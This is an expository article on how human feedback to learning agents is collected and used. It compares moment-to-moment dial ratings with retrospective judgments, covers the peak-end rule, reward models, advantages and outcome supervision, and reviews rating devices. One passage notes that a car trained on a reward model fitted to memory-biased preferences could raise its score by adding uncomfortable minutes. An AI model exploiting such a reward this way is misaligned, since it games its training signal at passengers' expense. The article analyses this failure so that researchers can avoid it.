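# Moment-to-moment and retrospective human feedback for training agents

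## When and how often people are asked to judge an agent

Many artificial agents do jobs where nobody can write a formula for success. For example, a self-driving car should give a comfortable ride, and a household robot should tidy a room the way its owner likes. Developers of such agents have to ask other people how well the agent is doing. They can ask repeatedly while it acts, or ask once after it has finished for an overall judgment. Psychologists have compared these two methods by having people rate pain or films, and the two kinds of ratings often disagree.

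An *episode* is one run of an agent's behaviour from start to finish, or one experience, such as a car ride. A *step* is the smallest part of an episode that anyone records or judges. A *rater* is a person who gives feedback, and a *trainer* is a rater whose feedback the agent learns from as it arrives.

### Two rides

Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car rates their discomfort once a minute, from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). Ride A lasts three minutes, and the passenger reports 2, 4 and then 8, when the car brakes hard at the last junction. Ride B starts with the same three ratings but lasts two minutes longer, and the passenger reports 5 and then 3 before getting out. Which ride was worse depends on how the ratings are combined into a single score.

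| Summary | Ride A (2, 4, 8) | Ride B (2, 4, 8, 5, 3) | Worse ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | 22 | B |
| Mean | 4.7 | 4.4 | A, narrowly |
| Average of the peak and the last reading | 8 | 5.5 | A, clearly |

Ride B contains every unpleasant minute of ride A and two more, so it is worse under temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding moments of pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*). The sum of the readings is consistent with this principle, but the mean is not, because any new reading below the current mean lowers it, and the two extra minutes average 4 against ride A's 4.7. The average of peak and end falls further than the mean, from 8 to 5.5, because the peak stays at 8 while the last reading drops from 8 to 3.

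Each of these calculations is valid. A sum measures a passenger's total exposure to jolts. A mean is better for comparing two driving styles over roads of unequal length, because the longer road would almost always have the worse total. The average of peak and end differs because it comes from a claim about how people judge an experience when asked about it afterwards.

That claim is the *peak-end rule*, which says that remembered evaluations track an episode's most intense moment, pleasant or painful, and its final moments. A related finding, *duration neglect*, is that an episode's length has little effect on its remembered evaluation. According to *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, lengthening an experience need not change how people evaluate it, so long as the peak and the end stay the same. *From Experience to Memory* traces the rule to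 experiments in which people moved a slider while they watched film clips and rated each clip afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues also describe a case similar to the two rides, in which people judged the discomfort series 2-5-8-4 to be much less aversive than 2-5-8.

Some limits of the peak-end rule apply to car rides. Kahneman and colleagues predict that duration will matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expected. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the pattern fades over several weeks and is weaker for everyday episodes that provoke little emotion. So people may remember a dull commute with no moment rated 8 as closer to its average than to its peak and end.

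### Timing and grain

Choosing between live ratings and ratings from memory involves two separate decisions, about timing and grain. *Timing* is whether people judge during the episode or after it. *Grain* is how much behaviour one judgment covers, from a single step to the whole episode. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the two as separate dimensions, which it calls "phase" and "granularity". Feedback during a task lets the agent adapt at once, but it requires timely prompts and a responsive interface. Feedback afterwards doesn't interrupt anyone, but it comes too late to help with the task just done. A single overall assessment is easy to give but hides specific errors, while finer feedback is more precise but may take the rater more effort.

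Crossing the two decisions gives four cells.

| | One judgment per step | One judgment per episode |
|---|---|---|
| **During the episode** | Live dial; experience sampling | Emergency stop; otherwise nearly empty |
| **After the episode** | Step labels given on a replay | Ratings and comparisons of finished episodes |

The live dial is the purest case of frequent, immediate judgment. In *GUIDE* (2024), a method for training agents in real time, the trainer hovers a mouse over a window, and the pointer's position gives a continuous value at every time step. Research on car comfort uses similar devices. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes drivers who rated their comfort in real time from 1 to 10. TAMER, an early system for training agents by live human reward, also belongs in this category. People need time to notice an event and respond, so every live rating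 has a *lag*. *GUIDE* handles it by assuming a constant delay, and if that delay is off by a step, ratings are matched to the wrong moments of the agent's behavior.

Experience sampling means prompting people at several times, often random ones, to report their present state. It belongs in the same cell as the dial but covers only a few of the steps. In the study *Car seat impact on driver's sitting behavior and perceived discomfort*, drivers scored their discomfort on a similar but fixed schedule, every twenty minutes from minute 3 to minute 183, ten times in all. Sparse prompts at random times still give a fair estimate of the mean over many rides, but they tend to miss peaks. If the passenger on ride B had answered only in the first and fourth minutes, the record would contain the 2 and the 5 but not the 8.

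People can also label individual moments on a replay, which spares them from having to keep up with the agent. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters went through episodes in which an agent followed spoken-style requests, such as putting a tissue roll in the bath tub, and clicked on the moments that looked like progress or regress. They placed about 14 marks per five-minute episode, roughly one every 21 seconds, and 5.1 million marks over some 365,000 episodes. But a rater who has already seen how a recording ends is no longer judging each moment as it happens, the way a live rater does. *PREFAB* (2026), a method for people to label their own emotions with fewer annotations, cites earlier work in which peak-end bias strongly influenced annotations made in retrospect. Labeling individual moments therefore doesn't guarantee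 that the labels are free of memory bias.

People can't judge a whole episode before it ends. The closest they can come during the episode is an emergency stop, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as feedback on an entire episode. A person who presses the button ends the run and rejects the whole of it. A passenger could also say, three minutes into a ride, how it has been so far, though they would be relying mostly on memory.

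The last category is comparisons of finished episodes, which a single study can combine with live ratings. In *User Evaluation of Passenger Assistance System Concepts on Public Highways*, passengers rated their discomfort on a 16-point scale after each traffic situation, and after four rides they ranked the rides from most to least comfortable. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), people in a driving simulator filled in questionnaires both during the automated drives and after each one.

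The columns of the table are the ends of a scale. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a scale that goes from a single state, through a segment of behaviour and a full episode, to the agent's behaviour in general. In their example, the owner of a laundry robot might mark each action in an app, praise the way it folded one item, judge today's folding better than last week's, or tell it that shirts go on hangers and don't need folding. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a compromise, which is to ask about single steps in batches drawn from one episode, so that the rater sees the context.

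Whenever and however often people give feedback, a study must also choose who starts the exchange. A dial always records a number, but an app such as the one in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) leaves long silences, because a co-pilot rates a manoeuvre on sliders from 0 to 5 only when it feels uncomfortable. Metz and colleagues note that silence can count as tacit agreement, and that people who volunteer feedback choose what to judge. A log of complaints may therefore be good at catching peaks in discomfort, but it is a poor basis for calculating the mean.

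### The vocabulary of the learner

To see what an agent does with all this, one needs some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state it meets. A *reward* is a number that scores one action in one state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Often a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones, so that for an episode $\tau$ of $H$ steps, with states $s_h$ and actions $a_h$,

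$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h).$$

If each point of discomfort counts as −1 and there is no discounting, ride A has a return of −14 and ride B has −22. Discounting narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it, because the extra minutes still lower ride B's return.

The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *advantage* of an action as

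$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. In words, the advantage is how much better the action is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state. Reward and advantage can point in opposite directions. Suppose a child runs into the road and the car brakes hard. The passenger's discomfort is 8, so the reward is −8. If the policy on average brakes late in such states and can expect −20 from there on, while braking at once leads to −12, the advantage is +8. A passenger who turns the dial down for the jolt and one who turns it up for the good decision are both honest, and they are answering different questions. COACH, a later training method, starts from the idea that trainers' signals behave like advantages.

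A *reward model* is a function fitted to human feedback that predicts how people would score new behaviour, and it is mainly used in place of a person. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the direct alternative, in which a trainer watches the agent and the agent adjusts its policy as feedback comes in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes having a person supply every reward as usually impractical, because it takes too much effort, learning stalls while the agent waits, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. With a reward model, people can answer a limited set of questions, usually comparisons, at their own pace.

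### What a training run does with the two rides

The usual way to fit a reward model to comparisons assumes that people choose according to the return. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for this, the probability that a rater prefers ride A to ride B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}.$$

With returns of −14 and −22, the formula gives a probability above 99.9 per cent that the rater prefers ride A. But a passenger whose memory follows the peak-end rule will usually choose ride B. Adding up the dial readings and asking the same passenger to compare the rides at the kerb can therefore produce opposite rankings.

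The disagreement then affects the reward model. Rides A and B share their first three steps, so the rewards for those steps cancel in the comparison. To reproduce a preference for ride B, the model has to give ride B's last two minutes a positive total reward, although the passenger rated them 5 and 3 for discomfort. A car trained on that reward model could raise its score by adding mildly uncomfortable minutes to its journeys.

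Live ratings also have a problem, because their sum depends on which reading counts as zero. If 5 on the discomfort scale is neutral and each minute scores 5 minus the reading, ride A earns 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 and ride B earns 3 + 1 − 3 + 0 + 2 = 3. Ride B scores higher whenever the neutral point is above 4, the average of its two extra readings. A preference for ride B could therefore come from a passenger who has half forgotten the ride, or from one who remembers it perfectly and regards a 3 as pleasant enough. One comparison cannot distinguish these passengers, but a longer version of ride B might. With a neutral point of 5, ten more minutes at 3 would raise the return by 20 but leave the average of peak and end at 5.5.

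Researchers who learn rewards from preferences know about the gap. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, state the assumption that the rater judges each step independently and then adds up those judgments accurately. They defend it as simple and mathematically convenient, not as psychologically realistic. In their experiments with people, they showed pairs of short videos side by side, on an endless loop and with no time limit, in the hope of partly offsetting the peak-end effect. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) instead lets the learned reward depend on the history of the episode. Its example is a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. What a traveller feels on a given day may depend on that day alone, even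 though the final rating reflects the peak and the end of the holiday.

A verdict on a finished stretch of behaviour can also differ from the sum of its steps for reasons other than memory. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people comparing segments responded to how much the value of the agent's state had changed from start to end, as well as to the reward collected along the way. A passenger may sensibly prefer ride B because it ended somewhere better, but the dial would not show this because it recorded only discomfort.

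## What each kind of feedback can tell a learner in theory

Adding up a passenger's discomfort readings assumes that a ride is exactly as bad as the sum of its minutes. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continuously records a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gives their total happiness between two dates. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) derives the conditions under which that area measures total happiness.

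### When live ratings add up

Their theory starts from *instant utility*, which is how good or bad a moment feels, as the person reports it at the time. *Remembered utility* is the person's evaluation afterwards. *Total utility* is the evaluation the episode deserves, and the theory derives it from the instant ratings with the help of four axioms:

1. Adding a neutral stretch, neither good nor bad, leaves the total unchanged.
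2. Making any moment better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.
4. If two episodes both improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking stays the same.

The first three axioms hold if and only if episodes rank by

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt,$$

where $u(t)$ is the rating at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but finding it is another matter. Suppose one passenger rates the two minutes of a ride 8 and 0 for discomfort, and the two minutes of another ride 5 and 5. The raw sums are 8 and 10, so the second ride is worse. If real discomfort grows with the square of the rating, the sums are 64 and 50, and the first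 ride is worse. Only the fourth axiom allows researchers to skip $v$ and add the raw numbers, so anyone who sums dial readings has already assumed it.

In practice, this means each rating has to include everything that matters at its moment. The scale and its neutral point must also stay the same throughout an episode and across any episodes that researchers compare. Finally, the order of the moments must not matter in itself, because the total depends only on how much time the person spends at each level.

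Kahneman and colleagues argue that the first condition can hold even though people's preferences depend on what they did earlier, because their theory adds ratings, not activities. For example, whether someone would rather take a strenuous walk or read a book in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. If tennis tired their legs, that already lowers their ratings of the walk, so the total needs no separate correction for the tennis.

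The third condition conflicts with ordinary practice in reinforcement learning, which usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, discomforts of 2, 4 and 8 give a return of about −12.1, while the reverse order gives −13.2. Kahneman and colleagues reject discounting because they evaluate the episode as a whole, not from the position of someone about to live through it. That choice is as much moral as technical, and Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems with both time neutrality and the separability in the third axiom. The theory also applies only where somebody has already decided that how an episode feels is the right measure of it.

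### Judging an agent's steps

This theory fits a passenger's comfort fairly well, but it is harder to apply to the quality of the car's driving. The tennis defence works because the past can affect how someone feels now, but the future can't. Suppose the car misses its exit on a smooth, empty motorway, and the detour ends in twenty minutes of stop-and-go traffic. The passenger is comfortable when the car makes the mistake and rates that moment 0. If the ratings measure experience, their sum is still correct, because the passenger reports the traffic when it arrives. But the worst ratings are given to steps where the car is driving well.

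An alert passenger might notice the missed exit and immediately give the car a low rating. This blames the right action, but if the passenger also gives a low rating for every jolt in the resulting traffic, the total counts the same mistake more than once.

The neutral point has a similar problem. Waiting at a red light may feel like nothing, and under the first axiom it should then not make the trip worse. An owner who wants a household robot to finish before dinner would not regard an idle minute as neutral, so a rater who enters 0 whenever the robot stands still leaves out part of what the owner wants. Order also matters, because a robot that mops the kitchen and then brings in muddy boots has done worse than one that does the same jobs in reverse order. Live ratings can capture this, but only if the rater scores bringing in the boots lower when the floor is clean.

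The scale may also change over time. Kahneman and colleagues expect it to change when situations differ radically, as between a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. A trainer's scale may shift to a lesser degree after an hour of watching an agent improve, so that a turn they praised at the start now seems ordinary.

### Rewards and advantages

A sum of live ratings is the return if every rating is a reward, but not if every rating is an advantage.

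Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best possible policy would achieve from state $s$, and let $A^*$ be the advantage measured against that policy. In a deterministic task, where each action has exactly one result, and without discounting, the advantage of a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

$$A^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

When the steps are added together, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. For a stretch of $n$ steps this leaves

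$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls the negative of this quantity the *regret* of the stretch. Regret measures how much return the agent lost by not acting optimally, so it is 0 for optimal behaviour and positive otherwise.

Suppose a car can start a three-minute trip on a back road or on a bumpy main road. The main road causes 3 points of discomfort in the first minute and 3 more over the remaining two minutes, so $V^*$ at the start is −6. The back road causes only 1 point in the first minute but leads into roadworks, and even the best driving from there causes 9 more. The car takes the back road and drives as well as possible from then on.

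| Minute | Reward | $V^*$ before | $V^*$ after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: turns onto the back road | −1 | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| 2: enters the roadworks | −5 | −9 | −4 | 0 |
| 3: leaves the roadworks | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | | | −4 |

The identity holds, since −10 + 0 − (−6) = −4. The first minute has the best reward and the worst advantage, because the car made its only mistake while the passenger was still comfortable. A learner that receives rewards has to trace the low rewards at the roadworks back to the turn. One that receives advantages is corrected at the turn, but only if the rater knew about the roadworks.

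Return and regret rank complete trips from the same starting point in the same order. The main road has a return of −6 and a regret of 0, and the back road has −10 and 4, so the gap is 4 points either way. For clips, the rankings can differ. After one minute, the back road is ahead on reward (−1 against −3) but behind on advantage (−4 against 0). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a starker example. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. Only the scrape has been penalized so far, so the first clip has the higher return, even though hardly anyone would judge it to be better driving.

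When an action can have several results, reward plus the change in $V^*$ includes luck, whereas regret compares only the decisions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate this with a vehicle that enters a tunnel and leaves by a random exit, where one of the exits leads to a collision with a sheep. A rater who judges results will favour a vehicle that took this risk and avoided the collision, while a rater who judges decisions won't. The researchers also found that instructions can influence which quantity people use. Training people, or showing them the relevant numbers, brought their comparisons close to the intended standard, while rewording the question helped only in some settings. In a follow-up experiment where people had to apply their training in a new domain, their comparisons did not conform to one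 of the intended standards, possibly because the exercise was too tiring.

A rater doesn't need to know $V^*$, which would be a lot to ask. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage relative to *any* fixed policy is a sound reward, because maximising it leads to the same best policy as maximising the original return. Someone training an agent to drive can therefore judge each action against one consistent standard, such as how a particular mediocre driver would do from the same position. COACH relies on evidence that trainers do something similar, although its standard is the agent's current policy, which changes as the agent learns.

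A rating of how well things will turn out, which is the action's expected return $Q$ without $V$ subtracted, is much less safe as a reward. Suppose a robot can either deliver hot coffee at once, worth 1, and then stand idle for two steps, or take a three-step detour and deliver lukewarm coffee worth 0.8. A rater who reports the expected future return at every step gives 1, 0 and 0 for the first option and 0.8 three times for the second. The totals are 1 and 2.4, so a learner that adds up the ratings takes the detour. Jia and colleagues prove that such failures can be large by constructing a task in which using $Q$ as the reward makes the learner lose at least a third of the largest possible return. People who answer "how is it going?" during an episode may well be reporting something like $Q$.

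### What one score per episode can teach

A learner that gets only one score per episode seems to have much less information than one that gets feedback on every step. The first kind of feedback is usually called *outcome supervision*, and the second *process supervision*. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines an intermediate form, with a label on every $k$-th step. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees everything the agent did, but it can judge whether a step was right only from how episodes containing that step turned out.

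That evidence can be enough. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that the score is the sum of hidden step rewards, which turns learning into a regression problem. Suppose a ride with three motorway minutes and one town minute scores −5, and a ride with one motorway minute and three town minutes scores −7. If $m$ and $w$ are the rewards for a minute of each kind, then

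$$3m + w = -5, \qquad m + 3w = -7,$$

and the solution is $m = -1$ and $w = -2$. Nobody rated a single minute, yet the learner has a reward for each kind. If every ride contained two minutes of each, the equations would all be the same and the learner could not separate them.

Some methods extract less. Bewley and Lecue don't know in advance which steps mattered, so they start by assuming that every step contributed equally to its episode's worth. For the same two rides, this gives each minute of the first ride −1.25 and each minute of the second −1.75. Averaging by type yields −1.375 for motorway minutes and −1.625 for town minutes. The order is correct, but the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.25.

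Efroni and colleagues chose this kind of feedback partly because scoring every step is more work for people, and partly because someone who has to keep rating an interface may come to like it less. Their algorithms learn while acting, and the total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ episodes grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$, so the average shortfall per episode falls towards zero. With a hundred times as many episodes, the guaranteed upper bound on that average drops to about a tenth. The coarser score is also noisier. If every step's reward varies randomly within a range of 1, the noise in the total grows with the square root of the episode's length, so over 100 steps it can be ten times as large as for a single step, while the effect of any one action stays the same.

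Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give the learner still less, only a label of "good" or "bad" at the end. They also drop the assumption that hidden step rewards exist. Instead, the chance of a "good" label is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-w \cdot \phi(\tau))},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of known features of the whole episode and $w$ is a list of unknown weights. The shortfall again grows with the square root of the number of episodes. This setting can accommodate a rater who follows the peak-end rule, because a designer could include the worst minute and the last minute among the features. The learner would then become good at pleasing that rater's memory, which may or may not be the aim. It would also face a harder computation, since the efficient version of the algorithm needs features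 that add up over steps, and a maximum doesn't.

Even when features are summed over time steps, the best policy may depend on what has already happened. An agent maximizing its chance of a "good" label may do better by taking risks after a poor start, when safe actions may not be enough, and avoiding risks when it is ahead.

The strongest case for whole-episode scores comes from Jia and colleagues, who study learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Many researchers had expected outcome supervision to need exponentially more data as episodes get longer. Suppose the recorded agent tossed a coin between two actions at each of 100 steps, and the new policy always picks the first. If the actions don't affect which state comes next, the new policy makes each individual choice only twice as often as the old one did. But it produces its complete sequence of choices $2^{100}$ times as often,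 so the exact episode is almost certainly missing from the records. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is the one that matters. If a learner fits step rewards to $n$ episode totals by least squares, its error about the return of a policy $\pi$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and the recorded policy take any given action in any given state.

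The proof has to deal with errors that cancel. A fitted model might overrate the first half of a ride by 3 points, underrate the second half by 3, and still get the total right. But suppose many routes lead into the same junction and many lead out of it. If the model overrated some routes in by more than others, it would get the total wrong for certain combinations of a route in and a route out, and those errors would show up in the data. The only error that can go undetected is one shared by all the routes in and offset on all the routes out, and that makes no difference to the return of any policy that goes through the junction.

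The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The score is the exact sum of rewards that each depend only on the current state and action.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- The recorded episodes include every relevant action in every relevant state often enough.
- The episodes already exist. Jia and colleagues leave the case of an agent that gathers its own data to future work.

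The first of these fails when people judge from memory. A peak-end judgment isn't a sum over steps, and collecting more such judgments only makes the learner more certain of the wrong rewards. The third is hard to meet when the state has to include the whole history. A language model's state is all the text so far, so covering every state means covering every text, and the advantage over the exponential bound disappears. That may be one reason researchers still collect step labels for language models.

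Because of the factor $H^{3/2}$, going from 10 steps to 100 makes the bound about 32 times larger, and bringing it back down takes 1,000 times as many episodes if everything else stays the same. The bound is an upper limit rather than a measured effect, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether the factor can be reduced. For comparisons between episodes, the bound has another factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. When one episode is far better than another, raters nearly always choose it, so a learner can infer little from their choices about how much better it is.

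Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. If a learner adds 5 to the reward for every step, the difference in return between two clips of equal length stays the same, so no number of such comparisons could reveal the change. But the change raises the return of long episodes more than that of short ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that, when episodes can vary in length and people compare clips by their return, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify the right reward function.

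### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Live ratings have one obvious statistical attraction, which is that there are so many of them. Suppose a passenger rates 100 steps, and each rating misses the truth by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the mean then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1.$$

Now suppose the passenger also arrived in a bad mood, which shifts all 100 ratings by the same amount, and that across passengers this shift has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over steps does nothing to it. The two errors together give

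$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.51,$$

so almost all the remaining error comes from the mood. With 10,000 steps the independent part falls to 0.01 and the total is still 0.5. A single whole-ride rating whose error has a standard deviation of 0.4 would be more accurate than the mean of either set.

Most real errors are probably in between. If a distracted passenger leaves the dial alone for ten steps at a time, so that each block of ten has the same error, 100 ratings contain only ten independent ones, and the error in the mean is about 0.32 instead of 0.1. Asking different people reduces the error due to moods. With 25 passengers whose moods are unrelated, the shared part falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Asking more people does not remove a bias that everyone has, such as a tendency to remember peaks or to respond two seconds late.

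A constant shift in ratings cancels out when the same passenger compares two rides of equal length in the same mood, but not when ratings are summed over rides of different lengths. If a grumpy passenger rates every step 0.5 points lower, a 100-step ride loses 50 points and a 120-step ride loses 60, so the longer ride looks 10 points worse by comparison for reasons unrelated to the driving.

### A learner that overweights peaks

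The learners discussed so far add up whatever they receive, and any bias towards peaks comes from the rater. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, a two-page paper by Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (June 2026), describes a learner that overvalues a path with a peak even though it receives an accurate reward for every step.

The task has two paths of ten steps each. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and nothing at the others. With a discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth about 16.05 and the peak path about 12.81. A small neural network with 16 hidden units had to learn these values over 1,000 episodes. The network did not choose its path, so the experiment tests how it evaluates paths, not how an agent behaves.

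The bias depends on *eligibility traces*, a technique for passing credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how far back the credit reaches. With plain gradient descent and $\lambda$ between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network rated the peak path above the steady one. Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the corrections. A reward of 10 produces a large error signal, which changes weights that the network also uses for other states, and one such correction can outweigh many small ones from the steady path. The bias disappeared when they switched to RMSprop, a common training method that scales down unusually large updates.

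The result comes from one toy task and may depend on how the learner was set up. Its training loss multiplies the squared error at each successive step by another factor of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the third step has a weight of 0.09 and the tenth about 0.00002, so the reward at the end hardly counts. Standard eligibility traces don't discard late steps like this, so the experiment would need repeating with a conventional version before the result could be attributed to traces in general. The result is also weak support for the paper's larger suggestion that the human peak-end rule has a similar origin, since the final reward has almost no influence and the experiment had no human participants. A simple precaution for anyone training an agent on live ratings is to use an optimiser that normalises its updates and to check the learned values against the plain sum of the ratings.

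## How rating dials and sliders work and how well they measure

The sum of a passenger's live ratings is meaningful only if each rating describes the right moment and the scale stays the same. But people rate by moving a dial or slider by hand, and they react late, forget to move it, or find it hard to watch and rate at the same time.

### Controls that hold their position and controls that spring back

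Papastefanou (2013), in *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device*, traces live rating to the late 1930s, when Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton developed the Program Analyzer to record people's reactions to media as they happened. It registered only whether a reaction was positive or negative. The broadcaster CBS used it, unchanged, until the end of the 1960s. Researchers now call the method *real-time response measurement* and often use it to study televised election debates.

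Most debate studies use dials, usually numbered from 1 to 7, or sliders from 0 to 10. Some devices offer 100 points, though finer scales seem to take more effort to use. Dials and sliders normally stay where the rater leaves them, but many joysticks have a spring that returns them to the centre when the rater lets go. *Quantifying the temporal dynamics of music listening* (Upham, 2011) describes another sprung device, which listeners in the early 1980s squeezed to show how much tension they heard in a piece. The spring lets people feel where they are on the scale, whereas they have to look at a slider on a computer screen.

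When a passenger stops paying attention, a dial that stays where it is left can overstate total discomfort, while a sprung lever that returns to zero can understate it. Suppose a car shakes its passenger for 5 seconds at a discomfort of 8, the ride then turns smooth, and the passenger forgets to turn the dial down for another 15 seconds. The recorded total is 160, but the true total is 40. Now suppose the car shakes for the full 20 seconds and the passenger lets go of the lever after 5. The recorded total is 40, but the true total is 160. The peak is correct in both cases, so either control is adequate for measuring the worst moment, but not for adding up the readings.

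Papastefanou reports that Maier and Faas pointed out in 2003 that people can forget about the dial. They also doubted whether anyone could tell which pieces of information a dial setting reflected, and they recommended push buttons. Nobody has to reset a button, and each press refers to something that has just happened. But presses give little information about intensity, and long gaps between them are ambiguous. Papastefanou built a wristband with a green and a red button that could register how hard people pressed, but counted only the presses. Viewers of a 45-minute debate pressed about 54 times on average.

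A joystick that springs back to the centre suits scales with a neutral middle, such as one from unpleasant to pleasant. Fayn, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Full throttle* that the spring may also pull ratings towards neutral. They cite a joystick study in which ratings clustered around the centre, and nobody knows whether the viewers felt neutral or the spring caused the clustering. For discomfort, where the scale starts at zero, a lever that stays where the rater leaves it makes more sense.

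All these devices record much faster than people judge. In *Development of a computerized 2D rating scale for continuous and simultaneous evaluation*, Hoeppli, Thurston and colleagues (2023) took a reading about every 20 milliseconds during a task of 3 minutes and 15 seconds, or roughly 9,750 readings per person. The picture that people were rating could change at most 20 times in that period. The researchers later thinned the data to four readings a second, which still left 780 per person. A statistical test that treats every reading as a separate judgment will greatly understate the uncertainty in its results.

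### Do the ratings agree with each other?

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. The reliability of live ratings depends heavily on what the researchers repeat.

The highest reliability figures come from comparing one part of a data set with another. Papastefanou lists studies from the 1940s in which two halves of the data correlated at 0.80 to 0.99. Papastefanou also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, for the three wristband studies, in which viewers watched debates at home. Alpha was 0.92 in one study (33 people), 0.91 to 0.99 in another (18 people), and 0.68 to 0.93 in the last (18 people).

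These numbers are less impressive than they look. Papastefanou divided the debate into 45 one-minute intervals and treated each as an item on a test, with the number of presses as the score. If all the minutes vary equally, alpha is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r},$$

where $k$ is the number of minutes and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between the scores in any two of them. With 45 minutes, an average correlation of only 0.2 gives an alpha of 0.92. What it picks up, moreover, is that people who press a lot in one minute also press a lot in others. An eager viewer who hit the green button at random all evening would help to raise it. Alpha calculated in this way shows that the device can tell people apart, but for judging an agent's behaviour it has to tell moments apart.

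Having the same people rate the same material again is a better test, but few researchers have done it. The only average Papastefanou gives is 0.53, from a 1992 study that repeated the viewing after a week. Participants rated their feelings the first time and the video's usefulness the second, so part of the disagreement may come from the changed question.

Maier, Maurer and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability and Validity of Real-Time Response Measurement*, compared two studies of the same German debate that used different instruments, one of them push buttons. By Papastefanou's account, they calculated how far responses favoured one candidate in each second and correlated the two curves. The correlation was between 0.46 and 0.69 for different passages but 0.38 overall, which means that one curve accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the other. Two of the researchers involved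 later called the correlations large, while Papastefanou considers them low to medium. Both the viewers and the instruments differed between the studies, so it is hard to say which caused the mismatch. If people also reacted faster with one device than with the other, comparing the curves second by second would understate their agreement.

*Validity* is whether a device measures what it should. Debate researchers usually test this by checking whether viewers rate their own party's candidate higher and whether the ratings predict who viewers think won. Papastefanou pooled the three home studies, which gave 69 observations, some from pupils who took part twice. After controlling for which candidate the viewer had preferred beforehand, each green press for candidate A multiplied the odds of naming A rather than B the winner by 1.08, so ten more presses would roughly double the odds. Red presses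 had no significant effect. Maier and colleagues had found that live ratings predicted the perceived winner in only one of their two studies.

The party test is an odd standard for training an agent, because a dial that recorded only the viewer's loyalty would pass it perfectly, even if the viewer ignored every word. The prediction of the winner is better evidence because it holds among people with the same prior preference, but it still concerns totals over a whole debate. Neither test shows that a low reading at minute 12 reflects something that went wrong at that moment.

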